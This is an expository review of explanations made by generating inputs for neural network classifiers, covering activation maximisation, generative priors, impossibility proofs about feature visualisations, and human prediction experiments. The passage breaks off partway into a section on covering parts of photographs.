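# Can Explanations Made by Generating Inputs Be Trusted? Human Studies and Objective Measures

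## How inputs are generated to explain a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers of images, sound and text are now neural networks. Training adjusts millions of numbers in the network until it labels most of its training examples correctly, but nobody can tell from those numbers why it labelled a given photograph "lawn mower". One way to explain the network is to generate inputs for it. Some methods build an input that strongly activates one part of the network, which is meant to show what that part responds to. Others edit a real input until the network's decision changes, and the edit is meant to show what the decision depended on. Both usually need help to produce anything a person can recognise, often from a second model that has learned what realistic inputs look like. The result then mixes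 what the classifier uses with what the second model supplies, which is why people doubt these explanations.

### Classifiers, units and gradients

An image reaches a classifier as a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). Much of the early research used CaffeNet, an eight-layer network trained on about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 classes. CaffeNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels, so its input is 154,587 numbers. It outputs 1,000 probabilities, one per class.

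Each layer consists of units, which combine numbers from the layer below into a single number, the unit's activation. A unit can be a single neuron or a channel, which is a group of neurons that together apply the same test at every position in the image. Units in the early layers tend to respond to corners and textures, and those in the middle layers to things like faces or chairs. Each unit in the last layer stands for a class.

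The gradient of a unit's activation has one entry for each number in the input. Each entry is the rate at which the activation changes as that number increases and the others stay fixed. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes the gradient as showing how to change the colour of every pixel to increase the unit's activation.

The idea of asking what excites a unit comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) starts its survey from this experiment. One could study a classifier the same way, by running a large collection of photographs through it and keeping those that excite a unit most. But if those photographs all show lawn mowers on grass,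 we can't tell whether the unit responds to the mower or the grass. Searching for an image from scratch seems to avoid this problem, since grass should appear only if it raises the activation.

### Activation maximisation

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced this search and named it activation maximisation. Write f(x) for the unit's activation on input x. The parameters of the network stay frozen, and the search looks for the x that makes f(x) as large as possible:

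1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run it through the network and compute the gradient of f.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + ε · ∂f/∂x, where ε is the step size.
4. Repeat until the activation hardly rises any more, or for a set number of steps.

After each step, Erhan and colleagues also rescaled the image so that its overall magnitude matched the average of the real data, because otherwise the search could raise many activations merely by making the pixel values larger. For a unit in the first layer, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels, the best image is proportional to the weights. Deeper units have no such formula, and the search may get stuck on a local peak. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starting images per unit and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern. But they used only handwritten digits of 28 by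 28 pixels and patches of natural images of 12 by 12, and the search worked less well on larger networks. The basic step has not changed since, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still uses it. The resulting image is called a feature visualisation.

### Why the plain search gives noise

With a modern image classifier, the four steps above usually produce an image that looks like noise. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the typical result as an optical illusion for networks, full of high-frequency patterns that activate the unit strongly but contain almost nothing a person can recognise.

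The same thing happens when the search starts from a photograph. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign it to a class they chose, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. They got ordinary photographs classified as "ostrich" with changes too small to notice, averaging about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. They called such inputs adversarial examples. The changes alter the classifier's output but mean nothing to a person. The effect depends on the direction of the change, not just its size, and the gradient supplies that direction. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the digits were still classified correctly about half the time, whereas adversarial changes around one sixteenth as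 large reduced accuracy to zero.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that such inputs can be generated without starting from a photograph. They mutated images at random, kept the highest-scoring ones in each round, and obtained unrecognisable pictures that networks classified with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a version of the procedure that favours regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88% across the classes, about the same as for natural photographs. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A picture that no person would recognise may therefore still contain something the classifier uses.

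There are several explanations for why this happens. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute it to the largely linear behaviour of the networks. Suppose a unit added up CaffeNet's 154,587 input numbers with weights of average size 0.01. Moving every number by 0.01 in the favourable direction would raise the sum by about 15, though no single pixel would visibly change. Olah and colleagues point to the architecture, since layers that skip across the image in strides create checkerboard patterns in the gradient, but they admit that they do not fully understand the effect. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) discusses a third hypothesis, that the networks may use features that predict the class well but are incomprehensible to people, and finds no consensus.

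If that last hypothesis is right, some of the static accurately shows what the classifier responds to, and removing it to make the image readable also removes part of the explanation. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) raises this possibility as one reason to doubt that attractive visualisations show what a network is selective for.

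### Steering the search with a prior

In practice, nearly everyone cleans up the generated input with a prior, which is anything that steers the search towards some inputs and away from others.

The older priors are hand-written regularisers. Researchers choose a penalty R(x) for images that look wrong and maximise f(x) − R(x). If R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, it penalises static and the image comes out smoother. Blurring the image slightly at every step has much the same effect, but it suppresses real edges along with the noise. Researchers can also shift, rotate and rescale the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that persist through these changes can build up. Olah and colleagues combined shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. They also changed how the search measures distance between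 images so that it moves more slowly towards fine detail. Their pictures are much clearer as a result. People chose all these settings because the results looked better, and did not derive any of them from the classifier.

Hand-designed regularisers improve texture more than layout. Searching for an image that activates CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit tends to produce several scattered pieces of pepper. The classifier may respond only to shiny green skin, or a search that changes one pixel at a time may be bad at assembling a whole pepper. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues leaves both possibilities open.

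The stronger remedy is a learned generator G, a network that turns a short list of numbers, the latent code z, into a realistic input. Often G is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which it trains against a second network that learns to tell its output from real data. The search changes z instead of the pixels. At each step, the gradient runs back from the unit through the classifier to the image, then through G to z, while both networks stay frozen. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for CaffeNet with a code of 4,096 numbers and produced images that look almost real, with single, whole objects in them.

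The 2016 team concluded that the classifier captures the global structure of objects even in its last layer. Two years earlier, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had looked at their own generated images, in which parts of objects repeat endlessly, and concluded that such networks tend to miss global structure. The two studies used nearly the same networks but very different ways of making the pictures, and the conclusion changed with the method. The 2016 team ran control experiments to check whether the structure came from the generator, but a reader who had only the pictures could not tell.

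Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, write the objective in a form that makes the compromise explicit. The search maximises

f(G(z)) + λ log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability density of the code under the distribution from which the generator's training drew its codes, and λ is a weight of zero or more. Mishra and colleagues used a standard normal distribution over 128 numbers. In that case log p(z) equals a constant minus half the squared length of z, so the second term pulls the code back towards zero, where the generator has had most practice.

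With a small λ, the search may reach codes that were rare in the generator's training. The unit then responds very strongly, but the output stops looking like data. Mishra and colleagues tried 27 combinations of λ, step size and number of steps on a classifier that detects singing in recorded music; the worst gave sounds with peak energies ten times those of real recordings. With a large λ, the output is realistic but the unit responds only weakly. If λ is large enough, the code goes to zero for every unit, so all units get the same output, which carries no information about the classifier. Setting λ to zero doesn't remove the prior, because the search can still only reach outputs that G can generate.

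A middle value of λ also has a drawback. If f is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to a class, and λ is 1, the objective is the logarithm of the joint probability of code and class. Olah and colleagues note that combining the two terms this way yields a generative model of the class, which produces typical members of it. A typical photograph of a lawn mower differs from a picture of what the classifier needs in order to output "lawn mower".

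### Counterfactual explanations

Feature visualisation describes a unit in general, but someone whose scan a classifier has marked as diseased will want to know about that scan. Counterfactual explanations serve this purpose by showing edited versions of an input that change the classifier's decision. *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues, 2024) lists the conditions they should meet. The edited input must get the intended new class and stay as close as possible to the original. The edit should also be plausible and, if a person is to act on it, feasible, which rules out changes such as becoming younger.

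A method that enforced only the first two conditions would return adversarial examples, like the images that Szegedy and colleagues altered to make a classifier label them as ostriches. Methods usually enforce plausibility with a generative model. One family of methods searches for a code z whose output gets the new class, with a penalty on its distance from the original. Some GANs instead learn to produce the edited image directly from the original and the intended class. Newer methods use a diffusion model, which has learned to turn noisy data into clean data in many small steps. They add noise to the original and use the model to remove it, while the classifier's gradient pushes each step towards the new class. Because the classifier was not trained on noisy images, these methods first estimate the final clean image and compute the gradient on that estimate. In medicine, researchers have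 used diffusion models to generate healthy counterparts of diseased scans, so that the difference between the two images marks the disease.

The same methods work on sound, as the singing detector shows. They usually operate on a spectrogram, an image-like chart of the energy at each pitch over time. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a small amount, so the search has to swap whole words or use a language model to rewrite the text.

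### Faithfulness and realism

In *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) found no agreed definition of what makes a network interpretable. Two narrower terms are more useful here: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation shows what the classifier uses, and realism, which is how closely a generated input resembles real data.

Suppose a supermarket's classifier separates apples from pears by colour alone and labels anything red an apple. A generator trained on photographs of fruit, used to produce an image that activates the "apple" unit, might give a realistic round red apple with a short stalk and a leaf. This image is misleading because a viewer will assume that roundness matters, when the classifier would also label a red pear an apple. A plain red square would be a far more faithful explanation, even though it doesn't look like fruit.

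Counterfactuals can go wrong in the same way. When a generator turns a green pear into an apple, it may make the pear rounder as well as redder because its training data contained few red pears. The rounding is an added change, one that makes no difference to the classifier. The opposite fault is a missing feature. If the classifier relied on the stickers that the shop puts on its apples, and the generator had never learned to draw stickers, none of the generated pictures would reveal this.

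Realism is much easier to check than faithfulness, because people can judge it by eye and there are automatic scores for it. Checking faithfulness directly would require already knowing the classifier's criteria, which the explanation was supposed to provide.

Sometimes a generated image does lead to a discovery that holds up when tested. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for images that would make a photo-captioning network produce "A bird is sitting on a branch". The resulting images showed branches and trees but no birds. When the researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The image generator had been trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it could presumably have produced one. The missing birds therefore hint that the captioning network doesn't need a bird in the image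 to mention one. The erasure test supports this, though the survey shows it on only one photograph.

Images that the 2016 method generated for the "lawn mower" unit contain grass, which makes Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues more confident that the unit has learned to respond to grass. They may well be right. But the generator also learned from photographs of lawn mowers, most of which were presumably taken on lawns, so it might add grass for any unit that responds to mowers, whether or not that unit responds to grass. The generator therefore brings back the ambiguity that the search was meant to remove, and it is unclear how one would tell whether the grass reflects the classifier's criteria or the generator's training.

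## What can be proved about generated explanations

The grass in the lawn mower picture casts doubt on the generator, but activation maximisation would have a problem even without one, because it finds only the input to which a unit responds most strongly. Knowing the location and height of a country's highest mountain similarly reveals almost nothing about the rest of the terrain. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) proved in *Don't trust your eyes* that, without strong assumptions about the unit, its most and least exciting inputs guarantee very little about its response to any other input. This limitation applies to the images that *Feature Visualization* presents as answers to the question of what a network is looking for.

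### Predicting a response from the two extremes

Geirhos and colleagues treat understanding as the ability to predict. A user who understands a unit should be able to predict how strongly it will respond to a new input. They accept that not everyone defines understanding this way, but the definition lets them prove theorems about it.

Write f(x) again for the unit's activation on input x. Each of the numbers in x lies between 0 and 1, and so does the activation. The user receives the inputs with the lowest and highest activation, together with those two activations:

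Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

This is generous, since a real search may get stuck on a local peak. The user then applies a rule D that turns these four items into a guess about the whole function. D can be any rule, including a person's judgement. The error of D is the largest gap between the guess and the function's true value at any input.

One rule is always available, which is to guess the halfway value for every input. Proposition 1 is the observation that this guess never misses by more than half the range:

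|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2 for every x

The rule requires no understanding, as it gives the same answer whatever the input. By Theorem 1, no other rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every function f in the class under study, the class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the user only has to decide whether f(x) is nearer to the maximum or the minimum. Here too, for every rule and every non-constant f, there is an f′ with the same extremes and some input for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

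The proof needs only two functions of a single number. Let x be the redness of a fruit, from 0 to 1, and compare these two units:

- f₁(x) is 0 up to x = 0.5 and 2x − 1 from there on
- f₂(x) is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 1 from there on

| Redness x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, the user is shown a fruit with no red as the weakest input and a fully red one as the strongest. The first unit does not respond to a half-red fruit, while the second responds fully. The user has the same information in both cases and so must make the same guess, which will be off by at least 0.5 for one of the units. The two activations differ at other shades too, and the average difference over all values of x is 0.5.

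f₁ has its minimum everywhere from 0 to 0.5, so a search might return a different image for it than for f₂. A slight slope on the flat parts fixes this. If f₁ rose to 0.01 at half-red and f₂ to 0.99, each would have one minimum and one maximum, in the same places, and they would still differ by 0.98 at half-red.

### How much the user would have to know

The user may know something about the unit beforehand. Geirhos and colleagues tested whether increasingly strong assumptions about the unit make prediction reliable.

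| What the user knows about f | Can the user predict f(x), even roughly? | Can the user tell whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits some set of data as well as possible | No | No |
| It is Lipschitz: its slope never exceeds a known limit L | No | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine: it consists of straight pieces | No | No |
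| It is monotonic: it never falls, or never rises, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex: it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) in two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A "No" here means that nearly every function in the class, not just one awkward case, has a partner with the same extremes, and that no rule predicts both well.

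The fruit example covers several rows. Both functions are monotonic and consist of straight pieces, and a network with one hidden unit can compute either one. For instance, f₁ is max(0, 2x − 1). Successful training does not rule them out, because each function fits some possible dataset better than any other function does.

Convexity excludes f₂, because a convex unit with its minimum at 0 and its maximum at 1 cannot have an activation above 0.5 for a half-red fruit. But Geirhos and colleagues prove that even for convex units, no rule can guarantee an error below a quarter of the range, and in this example the error can come close to half. One convex unit may rise steadily with redness while another stays at 0 until the fruit is almost fully red. Just before the second unit starts to rise, the two differ by nearly the whole range, so any prediction is wrong by nearly half the range or more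 for at least one of them. Convexity does not make the easier task possible either. The function f₁ and the straight line f(x) = x are both convex and have the same extremes, yet at x = 0.7 their values are 0.4 and 0.7, on opposite sides of the midpoint.

The failure for affine functions is more surprising, because a weighted sum is so simple. Suppose one unit computes 0.9 × redness + 0.1 × roundness, and another computes 0.1 × redness + 0.9 × roundness. Both respond most to a fruit that is as red and as round as possible, and least to one that is neither red nor round. But for a fully red fruit that isn't round at all, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. The search pushes every feature with a positive weight to its limit, however small the weight, so the picture doesn't show which weight was large.

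Knowing a limit on the unit's slope can help. Between its extremes, f₁ has a slope of 2 in places, twice the average, so a user who knew that the unit was never that steep could exclude f₁. But the user would need to know the limit in advance, and the existence of adversarial examples suggests that ordinary image classifiers can be very steep.

More pictures would not remove the problem, because two simple functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently near those peaks. Geirhos and colleagues therefore apply the same argument to explanations made up of the photographs in a collection that most excite a unit.

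### What the worst case leaves open

These worst-case results establish that a misleading partner could exist for almost every unit, but not that anyone has trained one or how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are very simple functions from large families of similar ones, so training could easily arrive at them. Whether it often does may depend on the data, and they leave this as an open problem. Solving it would require a much better theory of what networks learn than anyone has now.

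The result may also be weaker in practice than it looks because of how Geirhos and colleagues measure error. A rule that is right for almost every photograph still fails if it is badly wrong for a single input, even one that looks like static. They mention that they could prove similar results for averaged errors, but with constants that depend on the number of inputs. For an image of 150,000 numbers, those constants might weaken the result considerably.

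Borowski and colleagues showed participants visualisations of a unit and asked which of two photographs would activate it more strongly, and the participants did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict Theorem 2. The task was easier than the one in the theorem because the experimenters had picked one photograph with extremely high activation and one with extremely low activation. A person's way of interpreting the visualisations may also happen to suit the unit. The theorem implies only that the same interpretation would fail for some other unit with the same visualisation.

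Geirhos and colleagues note that anyone who scores above chance on the first unit would score below chance on the second. This matters in practice only if the second unit occurs in a real network. If most trained units respond to whatever resembles their visualisation, people will usually be right, although no proof could guarantee it. They still can't tell in advance which units they will misread. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose feature visualisations are unrelated to their behaviour on natural images, so such units can exist.

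The theory suggests that, in ordinary networks, units that behave more linearly should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues checked this on 84 units of Inception-V1, an image classifier, using data from an earlier experiment on how well people could predict each unit. They started activation maximisation from 20 photographs that already excited the unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps, which would be zero for a perfectly linear unit. The less the gradient turned in the first few steps, the better people had predicted the unit, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relation was weaker over all 512 steps, and a second measure, the distance of the search path from a straight line, showed none (0.02). Given these mixed results, their description of the evidence as very preliminary seems right.

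### What a prior adds and what it hides

So far the search has had no prior. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a regulariser could make affine units predictable again. For the two fruit units, if the search subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared size of the input, the best input becomes proportional to the weights. The picture for the first unit is then very red and slightly round, and the picture for the second is the reverse.

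Nguyen and colleagues point out that this penalty, known as L2 decay, amounts to assuming that images follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. In its simplest form this prior treats all features as independent, but the features of real things are correlated. A more realistic prior includes these correlations, which changes the result. The following calculation can be solved exactly and illustrates the change, but it is not a finding about any real classifier.

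Let x list the features of an input as deviations from their average, and let the classifier's score be w·x, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The prior is a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly the features vary together. The logarithm of its density is a constant minus ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x. If γ is the strength of the prior, the search maximises

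w·x − (γ/2) xᵀΣ⁻¹x

The gradient of this expression is w − γΣ⁻¹x. It is zero at

x* = Σw/γ

The picture therefore shows the weights multiplied by the covariance of the data. Changing γ makes the whole picture stronger or fainter but does not change the features' relative proportions.

Suppose redness and roundness each have a variance of 1 and their correlation in the fruit data is 0.8. A classifier that uses only redness might have the weights (2, 0). Multiplying these weights by Σ gives a picture proportional to (2, 1.6), a fruit that is both red and round. The roundness is an added change, because the classifier's score does not depend on it.

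Now let the weights be (1, −0.8), so that roundness lowers the score. This is a sensible classifier for finding ripe fruit if the round fruits are mostly apples, which are often red whether ripe or not. It subtracts the redness expected from the shape and scores what is left. Its picture is proportional to (0.36, 0), which is a slightly red fruit of average shape. Roundness is a missing feature, because the classifier uses it but the picture doesn't show it. Weights of (1, −0.5) give a worse result. The picture is proportional to (0.6, 0.3), so it is rounder than average even though roundness lowers the score.

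Weakening the prior does not remove the added change. When the score doesn't depend on roundness, nothing opposes the prior, so even a very weak prior sets the roundness to 0.8 times the redness. The missing feature occurs because the classifier pushes towards a less round fruit, the prior pushes towards a rounder one to match the redness, and the two effects cancel. Weakening the prior can stop them cancelling when the features have limits. For example, if redness cannot exceed 1 and γ is 0.2, the best picture for the ripeness classifier has a roundness of −0.64, so the feature becomes visible.

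An added change is also easier to discover than a missing feature. A viewer who suspects that the roundness in a picture is an added change can alter only the shape of a fruit and see whether the score moves. The viewer has no reason to test a feature that the picture leaves out. Geirhos and colleagues describe a case of the first fault with photographs. If every cow in the training data stands on grass, the visualisation for a unit that responds only to grass may show realistic cows on grass. Such a picture would pass even the check they propose, which compares the activations that visualisations and photographs produce.

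Counterfactual explanations inherit both faults. Suppose an edit δ has to raise the score by a fixed amount t while remaining as small as possible, and suppose we measure its size by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so that changes which are common in the data count as small. The best edit is

δ = tΣw/(wᵀΣw)

The edit points in the same direction as x*. To raise the redness-only classifier's score by 2, it makes the fruit redder by 1 and rounder by 0.8, though the increase in redness alone would have been enough.

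### The same formula in brain research

Neuroscientists already knew the product Σw as a way to avoid misreading the weights of linear classifiers. They often train these classifiers to tell from brain recordings what a person is doing or seeing. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain why a recording channel can have a large weight without picking up the relevant brain activity. Suppose channel 1 records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, with weights (1, −1), so the two weights are equal in magnitude although channel 2 contains none of the signal.

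In another of their examples, the two classes differ only in channel 1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1. Its output correlates with the correct class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone.

Haufe and colleagues therefore convert the weights into an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. They prove that, for a classifier with a single output, the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance of the recordings. In the last example this gives (1, 0), which correctly locates the signal in channel 1. Researchers still use the conversion; *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to classifiers of brain scans.

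This is the same product as in the fruit pictures, but the question is different. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who needs to know where a brain function is located before cutting. The pattern gives the surgeon the right answer, and the weights are misleading. For someone who wants to know what the classifier uses, the weights are right and the pattern is misleading, because it is zero at channel 2 even though the classifier uses that channel and becomes less accurate without it. A realistic picture may thus be a good guide to the data but a poor guide to the classifier. A doctor might reasonably prefer it for learning what a disease looks like, but should not prefer it for deciding whether to trust the classifier.

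In simulations, Haufe and colleagues showed how much information about the classifier the conversion can remove. They generated 100 sets of 64-channel recordings, in which the signal made up 10% of the data, a distractor 60% and noise 30%. They then trained three versions of a linear classifier, each penalising large weights differently. The resulting weights looked very different, and their correlations with the true pattern of the signal were 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. After the conversion, all three classifiers gave nearly the same pattern, with correlations of 0.96 or more. These patterns are excellent for locating the signal, but they don't show how the three classifiers differed.

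The result does not depend on the classifier if its weights are fitted by ordinary least squares. In that case w = Σ⁻¹c, where c lists the covariance of each channel with the correct label. Multiplying by Σ gives c, which can be calculated from the labelled data without training a classifier. Applied to the illustration above, this means a prior that matches the training data perfectly can produce a picture that shows only the class in that data.

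Haufe and colleagues note that weights and patterns agree only if the channels are uncorrelated, which is hardly ever true of brain recordings. The pixels in photographs are correlated too, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

### From the Gaussian prior to a generator

Most recent methods use a learned generator instead of a Gaussian formula, but the same calculation works if the generator is linear. A linear generator computes x = Az from a code z with a standard normal distribution, so its outputs have covariance Σ = AAᵀ. Maximising w·Az − (γ/2)|z|² over z gives z* = Aᵀw/γ, and the resulting picture is Az* = AAᵀw/γ, which is again Σw/γ.

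Real generators are nonlinear, but they are approximately linear over one small step. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output number changes with each number in the code. A gradient step in the code changes the picture by approximately JJᵀ times the classifier's gradient with respect to the picture, so JJᵀ takes the place of Σ. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves that, for smooth and reversible generators, a gradient step in the code is equivalent to a step along the data manifold, the curved surface on which realistic inputs lie, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the step size. J varies across that surface, so the features that a generator adds or hides may differ between starting images.

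If the generator cannot produce a feature, the corresponding entries of JJᵀ are zero, and the feature does not appear in the picture however much weight the classifier gives it. The stickers on the shop's apples are missing for this reason. If Σ is invertible, someone who knows Σ and γ can recover the weights by calculating γΣ⁻¹x*, although no one does this by eye. This calculation is impossible for the stickers because the generator never learned to draw them.

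*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the extreme case, in which the prior fits some set of data so closely that the search in effect maximises the prior alone. It advises against such priors for checking a classifier, because they can hide the failures the check is meant to find. A prior that fits the data less closely makes the images less realistic. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents a method that makes feature visualisations look more natural by fixing how much coarse and fine detail they contain, but notes that showing a classifier's spurious features may require unnatural images.

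## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response

The proofs do not establish how often feature visualisations mislead people about the units of ordinary networks. Researchers have tried to find out by showing people visualisations of a unit and asking them to predict how it will respond to other images. The task is usually a forced choice between two images, so a participant who guesses would be right half the time.

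### Predictions and ratings

A simpler test than prediction is to ask people whether the visualisations look meaningful. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this for 100 features of DINOv3, a large image network. A feature here is a pattern of activity across several units, which a search can maximise in the same way as the activity of a single unit. Four people and two AI models looked at sets of four generated images, described what the images in each set had in common, and rated from 1 to 4 how clear the shared meaning was. The people gave an average rating of 2.92 to images from the paper's own method, which uses a diffusion model as its prior. They gave 1.92 to images from MACO, which has no learned generator, although these images excited the features about as strongly.

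But diffusion models are good at producing coherent pictures, so the higher ratings don't show that the raters understood the features better. People who see four round red apples will agree that the shared meaning is "apples", even if the feature responds only to red, and the procedure can't reveal their mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on.

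Ratings can also make visualisations look less useful than they are. Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate, from −100 to +100, how intuitively the visualisations of three units explained photographs that excite those units. The ratings varied widely and averaged near zero, even though all three units came from a selection that seemed especially easy to interpret. Yet in the main task, the participants predicted units' responses far better than chance.

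A prediction can be checked because the network itself provides the right answer. The experimenter runs both images through it and compares the activations.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues tested units of Inception V1. Each unit was a channel, with its activation averaged over the whole image. Participants saw two photographs, the query images, in the middle of the screen, with nine reference images that strongly excite the unit on one side and nine that push its activation as low as possible on the other. They clicked on the query image that seemed more likely to excite the unit, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then learned the right answer. There was no time limit.

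Ten people familiar with such networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They chose correctly 82% of the time (±4 percentage points) when the reference images were visualisations made with the method of Olah and colleagues, and close to 50% of the time without reference images. In a third condition, which Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline, the references were real ImageNet photographs that produced extreme activations, and participants were right 92% of the time. They were also more often very confident in their correct answers, and gave them about 3.7 seconds faster.

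The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 units. Borowski and colleagues expected the experts to do better but found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With so few people, they could have missed a modest one. They also varied the number of reference images, since publications often show only one visualisation per unit. With a single strongly exciting image, participants scored 65% with a visualisation and 73% with a photograph. (The 65% comes from the abstract; the results section has 64%.)

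A year later, some of the same researchers repeated the comparison online with 260 paid participants. They describe this replication in Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

| Experiment | Reference images per trial | Correct with visualisations | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory experiment | 9 strong, 9 weak | 82% | 92% |
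| Second laboratory experiment | 9 strong, 9 weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second laboratory experiment | 1 strong | 65% | 73% |
| Online replication | 9 strong, 9 weak | 65% | 84% |

Participants did better with photographs than with visualisations in every experiment. Scores with photographs were also fairly stable, while those with visualisations fell from 82% to 72% and then 65% in nearly the same task. The experiments used different selections of units, and the online participants had less practice and saw only one kind of reference image each. It isn't obvious why these differences would lower scores with visualisations more than scores with photographs. The 82% in the original paper's abstract is the most favourable of the three results.

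Participants in the first experiment did only slightly better on the nine of its 45 units that looked especially interpretable, which matters because published visualisations might come from unusually clear units. Performance still varied a lot between units. The easy ones tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs as opposed to people. For one unit, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with visualisations but nine did with photographs, and for another it was the other way round. Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants answered correctly, and could not tell how the participants had done it.

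### Why extreme photographs make the task easier

Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to estimate the most that visualisations could help. They ranked 50,000 photographs by how strongly each one excited the unit. The weak query image came from the 20 lowest. Because of a minor bug, the strong one came from those ranked 91st to 110th from the top, but these are still in the top 0.25%. The experiment did not test whether people can predict the response to photographs between these extremes, which make up nearly all of those a classifier processes.

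Extreme photographs also make it hard to tell whether a participant was right for the right reason. Take the illustration with fruit again, where a unit responds only to redness but redness and roundness have a correlation of 0.8. With a realistic prior, the visualisation shows a fruit that is both red and round. Suppose a viewer wrongly concludes that the unit responds to roundness and ignores colour. If both features follow a Gaussian distribution, this viewer's expected scores are as follows:

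| The two photographs | Correct when judging by roundness alone |
|---|---|
| Redness three standard deviations above and below the average | Almost 100% |
| Picked at random | 80% |
| Redness differs by half a standard deviation | 68% |

The viewer has completely misunderstood the unit but still scores almost perfectly on the extreme photographs, because the very red fruits are almost always rounder than those with hardly any red. To reveal the mistake, the experimenter would have to show a red pear and a green apple.

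A score of 82% therefore shows that the visualisations carry usable information about extreme photographs. This is compatible with the impossibility proofs because those cover every possible input. The score does not show that the unit uses everything in the visualisation. People could also reach this score when the visualisation omits a feature the unit uses, if the features it shows are enough to tell the two photographs apart.

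The same doubt applies to the 92% result with photographs, since a participant can match the grass around one lawn mower with the grass around another without learning whether the unit responds to it. Borowski and colleagues respond to the objection that testing with photographs gives reference photographs an unfair advantage. They argue that the test should use natural images because people mainly want to explain how networks respond to them. That is a good reason to prefer photographs for predicting responses to other photographs, but it doesn't establish which kind of reference image shows more accurately what the unit uses.

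The comparison was also uneven because the visualisations excited the units about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the search once it reached the activation of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

Still, photographs are an important baseline because they require no search and no prior. If people predict a unit's response less accurately from a visualisation than from such photographs, the visualisation needs some other advantage to be worth making.

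### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Supporters usually claim that a visualisation can separate what causes a unit to respond from whatever tends to accompany that cause. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, the photographs that excite it will show whole faces, but a visualisation might show only eyes. Someone who learned from the visualisation that the unit responds to eyes should be able to predict how its response will change when part of a photograph is covered.

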